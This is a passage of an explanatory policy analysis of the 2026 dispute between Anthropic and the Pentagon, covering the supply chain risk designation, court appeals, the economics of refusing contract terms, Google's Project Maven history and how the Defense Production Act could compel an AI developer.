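On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. It also points to the conflict with Lin's judgment.

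The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Full courts grant very few rehearings, and three cases are a small sample, but they make a rehearing more plausible than usual. If the court agrees to rehear the case, it would normally set aside the September judgment until it decides again.

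In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Any appeal from her August judgment would go to the Ninth Circuit too. That court could agree with the D.C. Circuit about the First Amendment and due process and still find that Section 3252 does not cover a company like Anthropic.

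### What a Secretary could obtain by threatening designation

If the September ruling stands, a developer that refuses a contract term could lose that contract and every sale it makes to the Pentagon through integrators and cloud companies. The Pentagon can also act quickly. Hegseth carried out his threat within ten days of making it, while Anthropic waited more than six months for a ruling under Section 4713, which went against it.

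The threat would be most credible for terms about how a model behaves on Pentagon systems. A Secretary could demand that a developer drop its usage policy, remove a filter or train a version that refuses less. If the developer said no, the Secretary could argue that the remaining restriction might deny the military a function. OpenAI's safety stack, which can block a request, would seem to fit the majority's reading of "manipulate" even better than Anthropic's contractual limits did. OpenAI's agreement allows the safety stack, but a future Secretary could ask for new terms.

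A Secretary who wanted safer AI could use the same power. If a developer refused to protect the weights of the model it sold to the Pentagon, a foreign spy might steal or tamper with them. That risk is much closer to what Congress worried about in 2010 than a dispute over usage terms is. A Secretary could also argue that he cannot trust a model whose developer will not let the Pentagon test it for hidden behavior. Threatening designation might therefore get a developer to accept the security standards that Section 1513 calls for, even in an other transaction agreement.

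A designation would work less well for the testing clause, because that clause covers every model a company trains, and it cannot replace an act of Congress that covers the whole company. If a developer agreed to test the model it sells to the Pentagon but refused to test an experimental one that it will never sell, the Secretary would have to explain how the refusal creates a risk to the product the military uses. He might argue that both models share code or training data, but if they don't, the connection is weak. It would be weaker still in a dispute over price.

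Even under the September ruling, a Secretary could not openly exclude a company for its political views, but he could look for a term he knew the company would refuse and then cite the refusal. In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), technology trade groups warned the D.C. Circuit about pretextual national security findings in disputes over commercial terms. These groups have an interest in limiting the Pentagon's bargaining power, but their warning is reasonable. It becomes harder for a company to prove a hidden motive as courts become more willing to accept a refused term as a sufficient reason for exclusion.

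The Secretary would still have to find that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. The Pentagon told Lin that ending Anthropic's own contracts would not address the risk it posed as a subcontractor. That is a fair concern, but the Pentagon could have asked Palantir and other prime contractors to use a different model in the affected systems, without labeling Anthropic a risk. If courts took the requirement seriously, excluding a company that had offered to help with the transition would be hard to justify.

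The Pentagon also needs suppliers. It could remove Claude because OpenAI, Google and others were ready to replace it, and it still gave itself 180 days to do so. If several leading developers refused the same term, excluding them all would leave the military with worse models than those available to the public.

There is little evidence so far on how well the threat works. Anthropic did not give in. OpenAI and the companies in the May agreements accepted the Pentagon's terms, but perhaps mainly because they wanted the business. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what can make them a supply chain risk. A company facing that uncertainty may give up a limit before being threatened, and the public would probably never find out.

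Congress could reduce the uncertainty by writing "adversary" into Section 4713. That would protect a company that openly refuses a term, but it could also stop an agency from acting against a careless supplier whose products others could easily tamper with. A narrower amendment would provide that refusing a contract term is not, by itself, a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could still decline to buy from a company that refused a term, or exclude it if evidence showed that its product was dangerous.

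## What it costs a developer to decline

When Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" term, its Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Less than two weeks later, its executives warned in court filings that the government's response could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, Babu and Thomas reported. The size of a contract is therefore a poor guide to how freely a company can refuse its conditions.

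### When is a condition worth accepting?

A company that cares only about money should accept a condition if D + R + P is greater than C + G, where:

- **D** is the profit from the Pentagon contract itself.
- **R** is the profit from other business that depends on the contract, such as sales to defense contractors.
- **P** is the expected cost of being punished for refusing, which is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size.
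- **C** is the cost of complying, including any commercial sales the company loses as a result.
- **G** is what the company gains by refusing, such as customers who admire the decision. It is negative if refusing makes the company look bad.

Suppose the Pentagon offers a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion an agreement like those of 2025, with a ceiling of $200 million over two years. The agreement would bring in at most an average of $100 million a year, or 0.2 percent of the developer's revenue. If 30 percent of that $100 million is profit, D is $30 million.

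Suppose the agreement contains the testing clause. Outside testers cost $10 million a year, and the tests delay the year's main release by two weeks. If the delay costs the developer a tenth of its sales in those weeks, it also loses about $58 million in profit. C is then $68 million, so the contract alone doesn't justify signing. But if declining would also lose it $200 million a year in sales to defense contractors, R is $60 million, and the developer should sign.

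The cost of the delay grows with the developer's commercial business, while the contract stays the same size. If revenue doubled to $100 billion, the same delay would cost $115 million. As developers grow, they therefore have less reason to accept a condition that covers their whole business, unless the Pentagon offers more money or threatens a bigger loss. This doesn't apply to a condition that covers only the delivered model.

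Companies have to guess most of what declining would cost them, and some will refuse for reasons they don't measure in money. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic told the court that giving up its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

### The contract as a share of revenue

The same $100 million a year mattered much more to Anthropic when it signed the agreement than it does now:

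| Company | Annual revenue | Pentagon business at stake each year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in the example | $50 billion | $100 million | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $100 million | 1.8% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | $100 million | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | $81 billion | $100 million | 0.1% |
| Hypothetical AI start-up | $50 million | $20 million | 40% |
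| Lockheed Martin, 2024 | $71 billion | About $46 billion | About 65% |

The first Anthropic figure is its revenue for that quarter multiplied by four. The February figure comes from Particle News. Anthropic calculated the October figure by multiplying usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13, then adding a year's worth of monthly subscriptions (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). One strong month can inflate that number. Annualizing Anthropic's revenue for the whole third quarter instead gives about $68 billion, which hardly changes the share.

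Even these shares overstate what the 2025 agreements were worth at signing, because the Pentagon had then committed only about $2 million to each developer.

Lockheed Martin, by contrast, could not replace its Pentagon sales with commercial ones, so it would probably accept almost any condition that left it a profit. The start-up would also struggle to refuse, but it might have to if complying cost more than the contract brought in, as some small firms said CMMC did. The government would most want to regulate frontier developers, which need the Pentagon's money least.

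### Customers, suppliers and classified work

A developer can lose business beyond its own contract if the government persuades or forces others to stop dealing with it. In Anthropic's case, other government agencies were the first to stop. By March 3, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several others had stopped using Claude or begun to phase it out. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

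Defense contractors then began to assess their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about being associated with it.

Anthropic tried to reassure contractors that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. That didn't help much if they could not tell where they had used it. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade groups explained that companies use Claude to write code at every level of their products and often cannot identify that code afterwards. The Pentagon gave contractors 180 days to confirm in writing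 that they complied, but the groups' members said officials were demanding changes within days or weeks. Some members had found no workable substitute for parts of what Claude did, and replacing it would in some cases take at least six months.

The dispute harmed these companies, though they had no part in it. They could easily avoid further harm by relying less on any developer that might quarrel with the Pentagon. A developer that refuses a condition can therefore lose even customers who agree with the refusal.

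Suppliers were potentially a much bigger problem. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia does business with the military and also sells Anthropic chips it needs to survive. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic would have made Nvidia choose between the two customers. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, also work for the Pentagon. An AI developer can survive the loss of its federal customers, but it can't operate without computing power. The ban had no legal basis, but if Congress passed a similar one into law, few developers could risk refusing any condition.

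Besides the revenue, a developer that loses classified work may lose its facility clearance, because a company generally needs such work to keep one. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, so a developer that leaves may not be able to return quickly if it changes its mind.

### What happened to Anthropic's revenue

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated that the measures would cut the company's revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent if they stood in full. He estimated that the business as a whole would lose billions of dollars in revenue, allowing for the chance that some customers would read the ban more broadly than others.

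Anthropic's total revenue still grew, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Ehsan reports that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 within a year.

Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $380 billion, and Fortune (2026) warned that the designation could have "devastating consequences" for its investors. But in November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at more than $1.4 trillion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to invest a combined $26 billion in the offering. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed by May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so they evidently did not think that work required them to avoid Anthropic.

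Refusing may still have cost Anthropic money. Nobody knows how much it would have earned without the dispute, and a company growing this fast could lose $2 billion in sales without a visible dip. The California court also blocked most of the measures within a month, before many customers had decided what to do. Rao's estimate assumed the court would not block them.

Anthropic still treats the dispute as a risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further warning that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

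The prospectus also describes export restrictions that the Commerce Department put on two of Anthropic's models in June. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. This was a separate action by a different department, but it shows how much the government can harm a developer without using procurement law. A company deciding whether to refuse the Pentagon has to consider that risk too.

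Anthropic's government work recovered unevenly. In April, NASA and the National Security Agency, itself part of the Pentagon, began using the company's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited by the California court. By October, the General Services Administration was offering civilian agencies a discount on Claude. Anthropic has lost most of its Pentagon business for now because the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion.

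Anthropic was also unusually well placed to refuse. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors, and the share sale gave its founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Investors who wanted it to accept the Pentagon's terms could not easily replace the people in charge, a protection that most companies' executives do not have.

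### Google and Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 was much cheaper. Managers told employees that the contract was worth $9 million, though leaked emails suggested that Google hoped the work would eventually bring in as much as $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was about 0.2 percent of that year's revenue at Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $137 billion.

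Thousands of Google employees had signed the protest letter against the contract, and about a dozen had resigned. AI researchers were scarce, so Google could easily have decided that keeping them was worth more than the contract. The government did not label Google a risk or tell anyone to stop dealing with it, so P was close to zero.

That October, Google also dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. One reason it gave was that it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles.

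The military carried on without Google, and other companies, eventually including Palantir, took over the work. There is little sign that Google's refusal changed what the military could do with the technology.

Google then returned to defense work in stages. In December 2022 it was one of four companies to win a share of cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons from its AI principles, and that July it signed one of the Pentagon's four frontier AI agreements. In April 2026 it accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work.

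More money was at stake than in 2018, Google's rivals were already selling to the military, and employees had less power. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. A company can therefore sincerely refuse a condition and still accept a similar one a few years later, when its incentives have changed.

### Employees and users in 2026

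In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse what Anthropic had refused. Another 38 people from major AI companies filed a brief in the California case, warning that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly debating the risks of AI.

Users reacted too, by boycotting OpenAI and downloading Claude. On February 28, a day after Hegseth's order, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US rankings, according to Lightsource.

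These reactions could matter more than the contract. If a boycott cut a developer's $50 billion in annual revenue by 1 percent, the developer would lose $500 million a year, five times the most that a 2025 agreement could pay. But app rankings measure downloads, mostly by people who pay nothing, while Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Its coding tool probably contributed much more to its growth in 2026 than the dispute did.

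The pressure had some effect. OpenAI added explicit limits on surveillance within three days of publishing its terms, but it kept the deal, and Google signed its own classified agreement two months after the letter. Employees and users seem to have been able to improve the wording of a contract but not to stop one. Google's employees achieved more in 2018, when their company had much less to lose by listening to them.

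### When a rival takes the work

Anthropic's rivals quickly replaced it on classified networks. In June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider (Fortune, 2026).

When the Pentagon has several suppliers, it can more easily do without any one of them. This also weakens the case for refusing, because a developer that expects a rival to accept the same terms can reason that its refusal would achieve nothing. The employees' letter was partly an attempt to solve this problem. If Google and OpenAI had both held to Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon would have had to choose between compromising and relying on weaker models.

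Replacing a supplier still takes time, and sometimes there is no equal replacement. The government kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos because of what the model could do for cybersecurity, even while government lawyers were defending the exclusion. A developer with a clear lead can refuse much more than one whose product is interchangeable with others. As TechNet and the other trade groups warned, companies may also "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk. Harsh penalties discourage existing suppliers from refusing a condition, but they may also discourage other companies from becoming suppliers.

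### Safety duties and usage limits

Substitution works differently for a limit that a developer wants to keep and a duty that the government wants to add.

Suppose five developers have models good enough for the military. Four refuse to allow mass surveillance of Americans and one allows it. The Pentagon can do all of its surveillance with the fifth developer's model, so the other four avoid taking part but don't protect the public. A usage limit protects the public only if every capable supplier keeps it or Congress makes it law.

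Suppose the Pentagon requires the testing clause, and four developers accept it while one refuses. The four must still test all of their models. That would achieve most of the condition's purpose if the five companies were equally risky, but they probably won't be. The developer most likely to refuse is the one that would have the most trouble passing the tests or is in the greatest hurry, and the Pentagon can punish it only by buying elsewhere.

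A safety duty also burdens a developer more when its rivals are not bound by it. A two-week delay, for example, does much more commercial harm if competitors release their models in the meantime than if they have to wait too. Each developer may therefore refuse a clause that it would accept if all the others did. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by offering every developer the same clause, to take effect only once most of the leading developers had signed.

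Public opinion should also make a safety duty easier to accept. Anthropic won admirers by refusing to help with surveillance, but a company that gave up a contract to avoid testing its models for dangerous abilities would struggle to explain that choice to its employees, especially after promising the White House that it would hire outside safety auditors. G would probably be negative in the calculation.

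The Pentagon might not enforce a safety testing requirement. It was willing to lose Anthropic's models because it wanted more freedom to use everyone else's. If it excluded a developer for refusing a safety test, it would give up a useful model to protect people who are mostly not its responsibility. A leading developer might therefore refuse the test and reasonably expect a waiver.

Hegseth also threatened to take away Anthropic's option to decline by using the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude on his terms.

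## Compelling a developer under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the President make a company accept a government order and fill it before its other work. Congress passed it during the Korean War, with steel mills and tank factories in mind. If it applies fully to frontier AI, a developer that turns down a Pentagon contract might have to supply its model anyway.

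Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept orders. Title VII lets the president demand information, a power Joe Biden used in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, whether or not they sold anything to the government.

### In force until December 11

The act is in force as of early December 2026, but most of its provisions expire on December 11. Those provisions were due to expire on September 30, but Congress extended them in a one-sentence section of a stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The law passed 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

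Congress often renews the act at the last minute and sometimes misses the deadline. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the last 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone says agencies cannot issue new compulsory contracts during a lapse, although they can arguably still place orders under existing ones. A few provisions never expire, including one that protects companies from lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

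A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act until September 2031 but restrict Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A dispute over a software supplier's terms would not normally qualify. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August.

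### How a compulsory order works

Title I requires few findings by the President. *Priority in contracts and orders*, in the U.S. Code, requires him to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to find the company capable of filling it. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, he must also find that the material is scarce and essential. The Congressional Research Service describes this additional finding as a condition of using Title I at all, but the statute's wording is narrower, so an order for one developer's model would probably not require it.

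Title I gives the President two powers. Under the priorities power, he can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other orders. Under the allocations power, he can distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government used the allocations power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War, but has rarely used it since.

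For industrial goods, the President has delegated both powers to the Commerce Department. Commerce lets the Pentagon put priority ratings on its own orders, which it has done for equipment such as mine-resistant trucks, according to NDIA, a defense industry association. The rules begin with *Authority* in the Code of Federal Regulations and work roughly as follows:

1. The Pentagon sends a "rated order" with a priority rating, a specific delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is compulsory. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date. A DO rating takes precedence over ordinary orders, and a DX rating takes precedence over both.
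2. The company accepts or rejects the order in writing, within 15 working days for a DO rating or 10 for a DX rating. In some emergencies it may have only a few hours.
3. If it accepts, it delays other customers' orders only as far as it must to deliver on time. It cannot charge the government more than it charges for comparable ordinary orders.
4. It puts the same rating on the orders it places with its own suppliers, and they do the same with theirs.

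A company must reject a requested delivery date that it cannot meet or that would interfere with an order of equal or higher rating it has already accepted. It must then offer the earliest date it can manage. Being busy with commercial customers is not a valid reason to refuse the order.

Some other grounds for rejection are optional, and three matter for AI. A company may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, if the company does not supply the item or service, or if the company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. The last ground would normally allow a developer to reject an order for a model it uses only internally.

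However, Commerce can override any of these grounds. The Pentagon could therefore send the order itself, but might need Commerce's help to make a developer give up its usual terms or build something new. These were the rules in May 2025, and Commerce amended this part of its regulations in July 2026.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* makes willfully breaking the rules a crime and lets the government ask a court to enforce an order. The maximum penalty under the act is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but executives would take the risk of prison seriously, and a company that defied a court order could face much larger penalties for contempt.

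The act also protects companies from liability for obeying orders. If a rated order forces a developer to delay a hospital's work, the hospital generally cannot win damages for the delay, even if a court later finds the order invalid. But the government does not promise to cover a company's losses if somebody still sues it successfully. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), when it rejected claims by manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange for reimbursement of what they had paid to settle veterans' lawsuits.

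### The existing model on its usual terms

Suppose a developer sells access to its model through the cloud, under a usage policy that forbids mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It has declined a new Pentagon contract. The Pentagon sends it a DO-rated order for five million requests a day, starting on March 1, and accepts the usage policy.

The developer would almost certainly have to comply, because it already sells this service and the buyer accepts its terms. If it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, its commercial customers must wait. If it rents more servers to fill the order, it must generally pass the rating on to its cloud provider, which then has to put that request ahead of ordinary ones.

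Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes using the Act to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders as well established and routine, including for software. The First Amendment would offer a developer little protection against such an order, because it would not change the model's output or what the developer tells anyone about the model.

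Such an order can make a developer accept a customer it would otherwise refuse, but it can't remove the limits the developer places on all its customers. It would have been of little use against Anthropic, which was willing to sell Claude to the Pentagon with two restrictions.

### The same model without the usage policy

The Pentagon might instead order the same model but refuse to accept the usage policy. Whether the developer already supplies that product depends on whether the policy counts as part of it.

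The government could argue that the model has the same weights and abilities with or without the policy, and that only the contract differs. In Anthropic's case this argument had some force, because the company could not see what the military asked Claude or block a request. Removing the two restrictions would have changed the Pentagon's legal duties without changing the software. The law firm Jones Walker points out that Anthropic had already developed Claude Gov, which has fewer restrictions than the civilian version.

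Anthropic could reply that it had never sold any version of Claude without those two limits. A company that rents out cars but forbids racing does not offer a racing service, even if its cars could be raced. Anthropic could also cite the rule that lets a company reject an order when the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms.

Commerce could respond by overriding that rule or by using the allocations power, whose reference to "conditions" is broad enough to include terms of use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* bars a company from discriminating against an allocation order by imposing special terms. But a developer whose usage policy predates the order could argue that it is applying its ordinary terms.

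Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocations power arguably favors the government. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, told him that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk." James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, is warier of the allocations power, which has hardly been tested since the Korean War. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear language from Congress before accepting that it gave the executive branch a vast new power. The doctrine is less of an obstacle here than in many cases, because Congress plainly authorized the President to compel sales.

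The government therefore seems to have the better statutory argument, provided Commerce backs the order. But compelling a developer in this way would go much further than requiring it to fill the government's order before others, and a judge could reasonably want more evidence that Congress intended it.

A First Amendment claim about compelled speech would be fairly weak. A usage policy is mainly a set of contractual duties, and removing it for one customer would not force the developer to praise surveillance. The developer would have a better claim if the government had issued the order to punish it for publicly criticizing officials.

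### A model retrained to refuse less

The third order is for a model that the developer has retrained not to refuse certain military requests. This looks much more like a new product, because training takes skilled work and the developer would have to test the result to see what else had changed.

Baker reports that agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency believe they can make companies accept orders for products the companies do not ordinarily supply. He thinks Congress should have clearly stated that agencies have this power if it wanted them to have it, and Congress did not. The Commerce rules partly support his view, because a company may normally reject an order for an item it does not supply.

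The government could also argue from the act's text that retraining is a service it is buying, because the act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. This argument would be more persuasive if the developer had already customized models for the military, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, because the developer would find it harder to claim that it does not offer such work.

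Rozenshtein compares the order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones, which in one case would have required Apple to write new software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that helps courts enforce their orders. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests because Congress had not granted the power to compel such help. The DPA gives the government a stronger legal basis because it expressly allows compulsion, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something it fundamentally objects to.

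The free speech objection is also strongest here. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles, and could argue that choosing them is an editorial decision. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The government could reply that an intelligence officer using a model on a classified network would not mistake its answers for the developer's opinions. The Court relied on similar reasoning in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, finding that students would not confuse a military recruiter's message with their law school's. That reply is less convincing if the order makes the developer's own staff write training material they disagree with.

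Even if the government won in court and could order the company to retrain the model, it could not use Title I to stop the company's researchers from resigning, because Title I excludes contracts of employment. Staff who stayed might do the work badly, and the Pentagon would struggle to tell deliberate failure from an ordinary training problem.

The Pentagon might try to avoid this by ordering a copy of the weights and having someone else retrain them. But most leading developers sell access to their models, not the weights, so the weights could also count as an item they do not supply. The original act had a separate power to requisition property, which might have suited the purpose better, but Congress let it expire in 1953.

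### The threat to Anthropic

At Hegseth's meeting with Amodei on February 24, 2026, officials threatened Anthropic with the DPA as well as the supply chain designation, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). They did not publish a draft order, so it is unclear whether they meant only to remove the usage policy, which was the subject of the public dispute, or also to demand retraining.

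When Anthropic's deadline passed three days later, Hegseth chose the designation instead of the DPA. No public record explains why. One possible reason is that OpenAI was ready to replace Claude, so the Pentagon did not need to force Anthropic to supply it. Another is that an order would have kept the military dependent on a company that officials said they no longer trusted.

The legal risk may also have mattered. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply with an order under protest and immediately ask a judge to block it, which can take only days. A rated order is still a sale, so the Pentagon would have had to pay Anthropic, whereas the designation cost the company business.

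Many critics argued that the two threats contradicted each other. A DPA order would have implied that the military needed Claude, while the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep. Rozenshtein calls these positions difficult to reconcile.

A company can be both essential and a risk. If only one factory made a vital missile part and its security was poor, the Pentagon would have good reason both to require deliveries and to worry about sabotage. It would then try to fix the factory's security while looking for another supplier. Hegseth instead proposed either to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude or to ban it from supplying Claude, depending on whether it accepted a contract term. If he really feared that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models, forcing it to supply them against its will would have increased the danger.

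The contradiction weakens the claim that the designation responded to a technical danger, because Hegseth was considering the opposite remedy three days earlier. It does not prove that either measure was illegal on its own.

The threat could still have worked without an order. Baker has observed that a potential power can give officials enough leverage to get what they want. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the Pentagon's conduct would show many other companies how far the government was willing to go. Anthropic refused anyway, but it was unusually well placed to do so.

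### Reports from developers that sell the government nothing

Title I is poorly suited to imposing the testing clause because it lets the government demand goods and services but not set general rules for a company's conduct. The Pentagon could order a safety test of a model it uses, but the developer might reply that it tests models only for itself and does not sell testing. A President could try to allocate scarce computing power only to developers that test their models, but that would come much closer to controlling the civilian market and would probably lead to long litigation.

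Title VII is better suited to finding out what developers are doing. It lets the government require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony when it needs information to carry out the act. Commerce has long used this power to survey defense suppliers, and a company can receive such a demand without having a government contract.

In October 2023 Biden used it in Executive Order 14110. Companies that were developing the most powerful general-purpose models, or intended to, had to report:

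- what they were training or planning to train, and how they protected that work from theft and tampering
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous

Until Commerce set its own definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters, so the order covered some firms that trained no models.

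In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel AI developers to report information to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that September requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement on January 20, 2025.

Biden's order is the closest the DPA has come to regulating frontier developers. Unlike the Banks and Gillibrand bill, it did not depend on a Pentagon deal worth $100 million, and a developer could not escape it by refusing government work. It could also cover a model in training that nobody had bought, which CMMC and Section 1513 do not cover.

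The order's demands were modest, however. A developer had to report the results of its red-team tests, but it did not have to pass them, and the government gained no power to stop a release. A company that did very little testing would have had few results to report.

The reporting duty was also open to legal challenge. Rozenshtein says Republicans criticized it as overreach, although it was far milder than what Hegseth later threatened. Opponents could argue that safety results for a commercial chatbot have too little to do with defense production. That argument is harder to make now that the Pentagon uses frontier models on classified networks, since the military has an interest in what its suppliers can build and how well they protect it. No court ruled on whether the duty was legal before Trump revoked the order.

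Revoking the order did not change the statute, so a future president could require the same reports again without Congress passing an AI law, provided the act is still in force. The act's power to require information expires on December 11, along with Title I.
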